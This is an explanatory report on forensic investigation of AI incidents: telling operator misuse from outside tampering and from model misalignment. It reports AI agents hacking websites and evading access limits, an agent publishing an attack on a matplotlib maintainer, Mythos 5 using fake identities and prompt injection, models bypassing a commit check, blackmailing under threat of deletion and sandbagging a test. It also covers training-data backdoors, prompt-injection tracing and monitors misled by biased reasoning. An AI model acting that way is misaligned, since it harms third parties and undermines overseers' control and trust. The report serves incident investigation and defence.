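Sometimes investigators have a record of what an agent did but nobody's account of it. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce) identifies some 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents. The study found that agents had used urlquery.net, a web security service, to get around limits on their internet access, and had tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Aleinikov (2026), in *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)*, reports that OpenAI and Australia's prime minister confirmed the hacking of an Australian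 government service, so the attribution in that case no longer rests on inference.

Public traces can show what task agents were given even when they do not show the prompt. Asymmetric Security, a security company, spent 48 hours investigating the same activity using only public data. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found searches for Australian prescription figures, United Nations trade data and American university statistics. They inferred that somebody had set the agents a research task, possibly as part of an evaluation, and that the agents turned to outside services when they struggled to get the data. The team could not rule out access to sensitive information, because some of the agents' methods had left records that were erased or inaccessible.

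The operator's identity is less certain in two further cases. Cable, Chiu and colleagues reported failed hacking attempts against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) gives details of the American case. On 17 June, agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests, including a basic SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a web request. The data they sought appeared to match a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions from Google.

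That match suggests whoever started the agents wanted an answer to a test question, not a break-in. It does little to identify them, since other organisations can also run Google's benchmark. Transluce said it does "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although the tactics resembled activity previously attributed to the company.

Knowing which model was involved helps only a little in establishing what the user intended. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page includes a volunteer's report that names versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok whose agents tried to get past registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. Two other volunteer reports from October 2026 list both the model and the operator as unknown. Investigators can use a model's name to identify its developer, but that developer may have thousands of customers, and if the weights are public it may have no record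 of the use. Without the operator's prompts, investigators can't rule out either that somebody told the agents to get the data by any means or that the agents chose their methods themselves.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In one case, the operator came forward but their intent remained unclear. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written criticising him (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have told the agent to retaliate, either directly or in its "soul" document, a file of standing instructions that defines the agent's personality. Or the behaviour might have emerged from that document without anyone asking for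 it, since the agent could edit the file itself.

Shambaugh then plotted the agent's activity on GitHub, where it submitted code. His blog, The Shamblog, shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but it does not show whether the agent's operator sent it any instructions during those hours.

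The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". By this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, but had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its code, a typical reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The account is hard to check because no one developer has all the prompts.

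The soul document called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right and to support free speech, but it contained no jailbreak. The operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared or whether the agent had added them, which dated copies of the file could have shown.

In a final post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The 5% is better supported than the split between the other two. The speed of the research, the style of the writing and the 59-hour stretch all count against a human author, but they fit a directed agent just as well as an undirected one. Shambaugh relies on weaker evidence to separate those two: the agent apologised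 and attacked nobody else, it said that corrective guidance had come only afterwards, and the operator denied involvement. The operator could have invented the denial and the soul document, and had access to the agent's blog. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, so the operator remains anonymous.

### Vague and reckless instructions

Even if the operator's account is true, the operator contributed to the attack by giving a combative agent a public platform and telling it to answer critics without asking first. The harm would count as a malfunction, but that label doesn't reflect how much more likely the operator's choices made it.

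The same difficulty arises in tests by professionals. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, catalogued 19 troubling actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI emphasises that this happened "without specific prompting", which suggests that the methods came from the model. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on the people involved. The agents she discussed with Scientific American had been built by developers to find software exploits and placed in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible.

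A user can intend a goal without intending the means an agent uses to reach it, so it is useful to ask separately what goal the person set, what means they allowed and what they knew about the risk. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a competitor's prices, "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. Most people who say "whatever it takes" are asking the agent to try hard, not to commit a crime. If the agent had first proposed the break-in and the manager had approved it, the case would be misuse. If the manager had switched off approval requests after an earlier run in which the agent guessed passwords, the manager might still not have intended the break-in, but would have been reckless.

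An approval in the log is weaker evidence of intent if the person was approving hundreds of actions a day, since they may not have read the one that mattered. What they did after learning of the harm can be better evidence. The matplotlib agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack and, by their own account, gave it one correction: "you should act more professional". That does not show that the operator wanted the first post, but a second would have been much harder to call a surprise.

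## Evidence of outside tampering

If an AI system caused harm that its users did not want, an outsider may have tampered with the system. Outsiders can interfere with a model's training data, its weights, its system prompt, the documents and tools it uses, or the accounts and servers around it. Tampering with one of these often leaves no trace in the others. For example, a poisoned training document will not appear in a log of an agent's tool calls.

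### Training data

An attacker who gets documents into a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. The attacker may not need access to the developer, because developers take much of their training text from the public web.

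A few hundred poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant a hidden behavior in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

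Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with leading commercial models. But when the team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

The 250 documents are hard for investigators to find because they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about one token (a word or part of a word) in 620,000. Investigators who know the trigger can search for it. Otherwise, the developer can try to trace the harmful output to particular training examples, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such results only as indicators and give no accuracy figures.

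Another option is to prompt the model to reproduce its poisoned training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave 12 poisoned models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collected 6,120 outputs. Many outputs closely resembled training examples, and the examples they matched most often all contained the trigger. This method may not work on every backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor they had planted and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

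Suspicious documents do not prove an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a developer can include poisoned data by accident, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that non-malicious failures can also produce backdoor-like behaviour. For example, a model that is ruder to customers who write in capitals may just have picked that up from internet forums. The documents' history can help distinguish an attack from an accident. If 250 web pages containing the same meaningless string all appeared in one week, somebody probably planted them.

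Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. A developer that retrains its model straight after an incident could therefore weaken the evidence, so it should save a copy of the weights first.

### Weights

Someone with access to a model's weights can edit them or replace the whole file. A cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that protects logs, can reveal this. The developer records the hash of the weights file at release. If the file in use after an incident has a different hash, it differs from the released file. The reason may be innocent, since compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware also changes the hash. Investigators who have both files can compare the weights to see what changed.

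An attacker who can replace the file might be able to replace the recorded fingerprint too. To make this harder, the developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can make a new signature.

A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the developer signed it. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data in January, the developer signs the finished model on 1 March, and an incident follows in May. Checking the signature will rule out changes to the file after 1 March, but it will not reveal the backdoor, which was already in the file. The check also fails if the attacker has stolen the signing key, or if the server was running a different file. Customers of a hosted model cannot check the signature because they do not have the weights.

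To find a backdoor that predates the signature, investigators have to examine the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with 510 different output settings to make it recite training data.
2. It picks out strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. A real trigger tends to make the model process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and makes its output more predictable and less like its normal answer.
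4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model does.

The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful phrase after the trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger. When the scanner missed a backdoor, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it too low.

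These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The backdoors were also fairly easy to set off. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, so the scanner did not need to recover the whole phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model, and adds that it does not inspect an agent's external memory or the software around the model.

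Haselhorst and colleagues use a method that does not depend on memorisation. They train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts do not trigger the hidden behaviour, so the copy learns only the normal behaviour. Investigators then read the prompts on which the two models still differ most. Some backdoors stand out far more clearly than others. For one that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above normal. For another, which required the user both to claim a federal job and to ask for a policy position, it was about 7, while prompts that nearly met those conditions scored almost 4.

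The researchers also use this method to look for political censorship, which a developer may have trained into a model on purpose. A strong result is therefore evidence of a hidden behaviour, but it does not identify who put it there.

After an incident, investigators know what the model did and can try to work back from that to a backdoor's trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this approach in an Alignment Forum post, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not random strings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. If the transcript has survived, it is probably a better place to start, because whatever set off the backdoor must have been in the model's context.

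Internal evidence can mislead even when it looks clear. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some internal features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the model's behaviour. Investigators who find such a feature should test whether suppressing it stops the behaviour.

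Investigators should also read the tool logs, since the conversation may look normal. The backdoors in *SilentCall* (2026) cause hidden tool calls while the user gets the usual reply.

### System prompt and configuration

A system prompt is much easier to change than weights, because it is written in ordinary language and a change takes effect at once.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI's explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering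 for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI also said the change had bypassed its code review process, and it promised new checks on employees' changes to the prompt.

If this is right, the incident was an attack, even though the person responsible worked for xAI, because they had no authority to make the change. A new instruction in the prompt would explain why the behaviour started suddenly, why one topic kept coming up in unrelated conversations, and why Grok apparently returned to normal the next day. But an authorised change that xAI later regretted would have looked the same from outside.

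A change log that records who edited the prompt, what they changed and who approved it could settle whether an outsider tampered with it. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI did not disclose who changed Grok's prompt or how. Grok described a system prompt that told it to accept the white genocide narrative as real, but this is weak evidence because chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

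xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, Grok's system prompts appeared on GitHub, which keeps a dated history of edits. This should make future explanations easier to check, provided that the published prompts are the ones Grok actually uses.

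Operators can directly test whether an edit to the prompt caused a model's strange replies if they save every version of the prompt and record which version each request used. They can then put the same questions to the model with the old prompt and the new one. If the strange replies appear only with the new prompt, the edit caused them. Identifying the editor is harder, since an intruder may have used an administrator's account or changed the live prompt while bypassing the logging system.

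### Documents and tools

Evidence of a prompt injection is usually in the model's context, but investigators still have to show that the planted text caused the harm. A simple log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email but, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, it may not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) warns that invisible control characters can hide injected commands, so investigators also need the raw text, because a screenshot of the page would leave those characters out.

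Context attribution means finding which passage in the context caused an output. The obvious method is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the output changes. This fails if an attacker plants the same instruction twice, because the output stays the same when either copy is removed, so both look harmless.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction five times in long documents and used each method to pick the five most influential passages. When they removed passages one at a time, only 17% of the passages picked contained the planted instruction, compared with 99% when they used their own method.

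AttnTrace identifies planted passages using attention weights, the numbers in a model that set how much each earlier token affects the next one. It scores a passage by its few highest weights, because most words in a planted instruction carry little information. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random samples of the passages, so that copies of the same instruction split the attention weight less often. In tests on the HotpotQA question set, where false passages had misled the model, 95% of the passages it named were planted, and it found 95% of the planted ones. The best earlier method scored 80% on both measures and took 135 seconds per case, compared with 8 for AttnTrace.

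AttnTrace returns a fixed number of passages, five by default, even if nobody has planted anything, in which case all five would be false leads. When the researchers planted three passages, 58% to 75% of those it returned were malicious. Investigators therefore have to read the passages, and can then remove them and run the model again. In the researchers' tests of prompt injection, this cut the attacks' success rate from 57–86% to 1–3%.

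Outsiders usually cannot see a closed model's attention weights. Wang and colleagues suggest running the text through an open model instead, but this shows what influenced the substitute, which may have reacted differently. Asking the original model to cite the passages it relied on is not a good alternative, because only 22% of the passages cited in one test were planted, and a planted instruction can also tell the model to cite something else.

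Agents are harder to investigate because one planted instruction can cause several tool calls, mixed in with legitimate ones. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download some software and upload it to GitHub. An instruction on the download page causes the agent to register an attacker's login key and then clear its own working memory while it continues the user's task.

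The AgentTracer system starts from the harmful action and works backwards. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the information that led to it, then checks which calls fall outside the user's request. If the chain of unauthorised calls leads back to outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection. If it does not, the agent may have made an error.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, hidden among 9,000 harmless tool calls. It found the exact line where the planted text entered the log in 94.17% of cases, and on average 93.56% of the calls it attributed to an attack were part of that attack. In a smaller comparison, the general-purpose coding agent Codex found the right line 70% of the time, compared with 94% for AgentTracer. AgentTracer depends heavily on the agent's reasoning. When the researchers linked calls in chronological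 order instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%.

These tests do not show how often AgentTracer would blame an injection for an agent's own error, because every harmful event in the accuracy tests came from an attack. An investigator choosing between attack and malfunction most needs to know that rate. The system also treats any outside content as a possible source of injection, so if an agent misread an innocent web page and deleted a file, the chain could lead back to that page. In a separate test without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.5%. It also flagged 25 steps where the agent had strayed from its task on its own. An investigator should open the page that AgentTracer identifies and check whether it contains an instruction.

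Planted text can also stay in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session, in which case the incident log will not show where the text came from. In an exploratory test on 45 such cases, AgentTracer found the entry point more than 85% of the time.

Attribution can correctly identify what influenced an action without showing whether the action was legitimate. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the search result has to influence the payment. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases of this kind and changed only whether the missing detail came from the user or from a legitimate tool. The influence score they tested moved towards "attack" in all 24. On average, it moved further than when they replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. Investigators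 therefore also have to compare the action with what the user asked for.

### Credentials and infrastructure

An attack on an AI system can begin as an ordinary break-in, in which case the best evidence may be ordinary security records. One example is the destructive prompt inserted into Amazon's coding assistant Q. *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (SC Media, 2025) reports that the hacker claimed to have submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July 2025 and been given administrator credentials. The prompt went out four days later in an official release, version 1.84.0. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times in total, but this figure does not show how many received that version.

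AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an access token in the system that built the extension had broader permissions than it should have. A hacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process included that code automatically. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released a new version.

The most useful evidence was in the repository and the build system. A scan of the model's weights probably would not have helped, because the hacker's prompt was in the extension's code. Checking the download's hash would not have helped either, because a file that matches the SHA-256 fingerprint in AWS's bulletin for version 1.84.0 is exactly what Amazon released, including the hacker's prompt.

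TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* reports that the prompt told the model it was a cleanup agent. If the code had worked, a transcript might therefore have looked like a cleanup that went too far, and a customer investigating alone could reasonably have called it a malfunction. Several customers sharing their findings would have had a better chance of tracing the problem to the update, but they would still have needed Amazon's records to learn whether an employee or an intruder wrote the harmful lines.

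An agent's tool log may not record what malicious code does, just as it might not have recorded ROME's tunnel. Investigators then need the operating system's records of running programs, file changes and network connections. Microsoft describes a related attack that hides ordinary malware in a model file, so that loading the model runs it. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence, because the malware is in the file rather than in what the model has learned.

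### Clean results and convenient explanations

Finding no tampering is strong evidence that none occurred only if the search would probably have detected it. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a backdoor. If their scanner detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its main test, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3%. But that test used simple backdoors with fixed triggers. If the scanner would detect only half of real attackers' backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that attackers may design backdoors to evade inspection and poisoning to resist tracing. If nobody kept the prompts or documents from the incident, finding no injection in the remaining logs is very weak evidence that none occurred.

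The small number of known attacks is weak evidence too. Bieringer and colleagues surveyed incident collections in June 2024 and knew of only one focused on AI security, which contained 32 incidents. Most of the others relied on public sources such as research papers and news reports, so they would miss attacks that victims did not disclose or never recognised.

Attackers benefit if their work looks like a malfunction, because the victim may then rewrite the agent's instructions without revoking the stolen credentials or looking for an intruder. A malfunction is a plausible explanation because agents sometimes delete data without outside interference, as happened at PocketOS.

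Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. A company that calls an attack a malfunction can avoid admitting that an intruder got in and may have seen customers' data. Blaming an outsider or a lone employee can protect its product's reputation. The choice may also affect insurance and legal liability. xAI's account of Grok may be entirely correct despite these incentives, but it deserves less weight than AWS's account of the Q case because outsiders could check part of what AWS said. The hacker had put the code in a public repository, and customers had copies of the release that contained it. xAI could make its account similarly checkable by publishing the altered prompt and the log entry for the change, with the employee's name removed.

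## Evidence that the model itself misbehaved

If nobody asked for the harm and nobody tampered with the system, investigators have to work out why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post accompanying the 2026 paper *Model Incrimination*, calls this work model forensics. The paper sets out a method for telling a mistake from misalignment. Researchers read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations, then change its instructions or surroundings and check whether its behaviour changes as each explanation predicts. Nobody can look up a model's true reason for an action, so the method relies on agreement between independent experiments.

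### How an investigation proceeds

Investigators have to reproduce the incident before they can test anything, which requires at least the transcript and a snapshot of the agent's files. They then restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript many times, because one rerun may be unrepresentative. During one of the security exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems, an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript, the model usually went on attacking.

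The number of reruns needed depends on how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 13% of runs, five reruns have about a 50% chance of showing no misbehavior, and 20 reruns have a 6% chance. Investigators need over 300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves that rate.

The chain of thought is the best place to look for explanations, because models sometimes misbehave for reasons that are hard to guess. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after testers fed it fake defamatory material about the company. The model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore, but its response looked like deception.

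To test an explanation, investigators use counterfactual reruns, in which they run the model again in the same situation with one thing changed. Suppose they suspect that a deadline in the prompt made an agent skip a safety check, but the agent still skips the check after they delete the deadline. The deadline may still have been a cause. As with planted instructions, a second copy may have had the same effect, or a spending limit may have been enough by itself. An edit can also change more than investigators intended. If they replace the deadline with "take as long as you need" and the agent runs the check, it may be responding to the hint of caution in the new wording rather than to the deadline's removal.

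Some of Anthropic's runs lasted up to 34 hours, too long to test every step. The post suggests repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. If the model nearly always does the harmful thing when restarted from step 800 but rarely from step 400, something between those steps probably contributed, and investigators can try step 600 next.

Knowing which factor matters does not explain why it matters, so investigators also derive predictions from each explanation and test them. The post treats a confirmed prediction as substantial evidence for an explanation and a failed one as weak evidence against it, because the experiment may have been badly designed. That is fair for a single test, but an investigator who excuses every failure can keep a favourite theory indefinitely. A positive control guards against this. For example, a test for cover-ups should first catch a model that researchers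 have told to cover something up.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

One of the paper's case studies is about a small act of disobedience by Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Researchers asked it to add a check to a software library that would run before every commit (a saved set of changes) and look for type errors, where code uses the wrong kind of data. The model then had to commit a marker file. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or disobey its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

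The model's chain of thought suggested that it used workarounds out of laziness. It often wrote remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", or argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. If it was avoiding effort, it should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix, and its rate of workarounds did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. That decline could also occur if the model was unable to fix so many errors, but its remarks about effort favour laziness.

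The model apparently knew that its job included fixing the old errors. When the researchers described the situation to it in the third person, it never advised against fixing them. If it had thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice.

The researchers still had to find out whether the model knew that the developer would object. They reasoned that if it knew, it would try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after doing the job properly.

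The post concludes that the laziness is real but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment, and it warns that this could easily be wrong. The model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or had another reason not to hide anything. A model can also knowingly break an instruction without concealing it, as an employee might openly ignore a rule they think is silly. The model's claim that its approach was more proper than the user's suggests that it had noticed the conflict. Under the definitions used here, that makes the workaround closer to misalignment than the post concludes, though of a mild kind.

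### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

The post lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people when faced with deletion, which looks like self-preservation. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what that meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on how often they resorted to blackmail.

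The instruction therefore accounts for most of the blackmail, but something else must explain the 18% of runs in which the model still blackmailed people. That rate is high enough to make the model unusable.

Several other cases were explained by how the model interpreted its instructions. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading documentation about what would happen if it scored too well, which it often took as an instruction to underperform. Gemini 3 Pro disobeyed an order to use only one tool when that tool was corrupted, but obeyed once the prompt explained what to do if the tool failed. Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to improve a prompt for solving maths problems in general, but it often copied material from the practice set into the prompt. It stopped when it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

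An act can be a malfunction even when its cause is ordinary. If a badly worded line in the prompt leads a model to blackmail someone, the victim is harmed just the same, and neither the user nor an outsider wanted it. The cause does affect the repair, because an operator can rewrite the line the same day. The developer should still worry, since other operators will write similar lines in good faith. An operator who knows what the line does and leaves it in bears more of the responsibility. If the prompt actually asked for the harm, the case may be misuse.

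Researchers also disagree about which causes are ordinary. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it was overzealous in pursuing the user's goals, and the post counts this cause as benign. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the security exercises describes reckless actions by the same model as an earlier, milder form of misalignment. Excessive zeal is less frightening than a hidden goal, but it is still misalignment if the model registers that the user would object.

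### The UK AI Security Institute's incident and replays

Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project during a test by AISI in July 2026. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

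AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the team then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of them. Anthropic says this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst one, the model used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. The injection failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

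Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, the attack was a mistake. In August AISI was still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI investigated this with a series of replays, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces and a longer technical report describes in detail.

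Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started their tests from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code. A model's context has limited room, so during long tasks the software periodically condenses the earlier record into a summary, and the model continues from there. The team replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran each version 25 times for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was within the exercise's scope and whether it would harm a real person.

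With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it prepared or carried out the attack in every run. When the team added an explicit ban, a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in only 3 of 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, evidence to the contrary should have reduced the attacks. It did not, so the belief it stated was probably not the main cause. The results fit a model that will take almost any route to finish its task unless someone forbids it. The three runs in which it ignored the ban are the most worrying. However, a ban would normally come from the operator or user, not from a summary, and this summary also contained contradictory statements.

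Anthropic found much the same in a separate incident where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

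Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and examined its reasons. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, though many human programmers have such files. In 34% it argued circularly that the exercise must be solvable, so this route must be part of it. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model had been released that June. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors and all the invalid arguments favoured continuing.

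The one-sidedness of the model's reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and any model that reasons badly will tend to produce more bad arguments for the wrong answer than for the right one. Anthropic's test on the PyPI incident is more convincing. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run in isolation, and they were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been while pursuing its task. AISI likewise found that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence did not support this.

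The cause of this reasoning is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, but acknowledge that they lack the information about training needed to check. Anthropic, which has that information, found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence against a direct reward for it. Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause.

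The replays favour classifying the incident as misalignment rather than an innocent mistake. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". But the model still appeared to be trying to complete its assigned task, and AISI accepts that its own design choices helped make the attack possible. The test also could not separate every possible motive. A model might keep going because it is driven to finish the task or because it habitually treats every puzzle as solvable, and the two might need different training to correct. A model might also have no single consistent motive. The post on model forensics suggests that one part of a model's internal processing could drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it.

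### Reasoning text as evidence

Anthropic's first account of the security exercises attributed the break-ins to the models' mistaken beliefs, but it relied too heavily on the chain of thought. The company now accepts that the models' statements were not enough to establish what they believed.

Often the transcript does not mention the harm at all. In AISI's replays, models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have failed to consider the harm, which would be a mistake, or considered it without writing it down, which would be misalignment. Investigators cannot tell which happened from the transcript alone.

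Questioning the model afterwards helps only a little because the answers depend on the wording. When AISI asked seven models whether the attack would harm a real person, six often attacked in situations where they said it would. When it asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models' answers clearly conflicted with their actions. In the PyPI case, Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

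Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run finishes. They caught the other incidents Anthropic tested but would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. A monitor that judged the uploads and network connections without reading the model's explanation would avoid this error, but it would lack the reasoning that can reveal a plan early.

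A model's reasoning is worth keeping even when it is unreliable, because investigators can test the explanations it suggests. The post warns that this could become harder if future models reason in a form people cannot read. A monitor might still accurately answer yes-or-no questions about such a model, but investigators would have to think of the right questions. Few would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken defamatory search results for an attack.

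### Models that suspect a test

A replay can give misleading results if the model suspects that it is in one. The model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake, or behave better than usual if it thinks researchers are testing its alignment.

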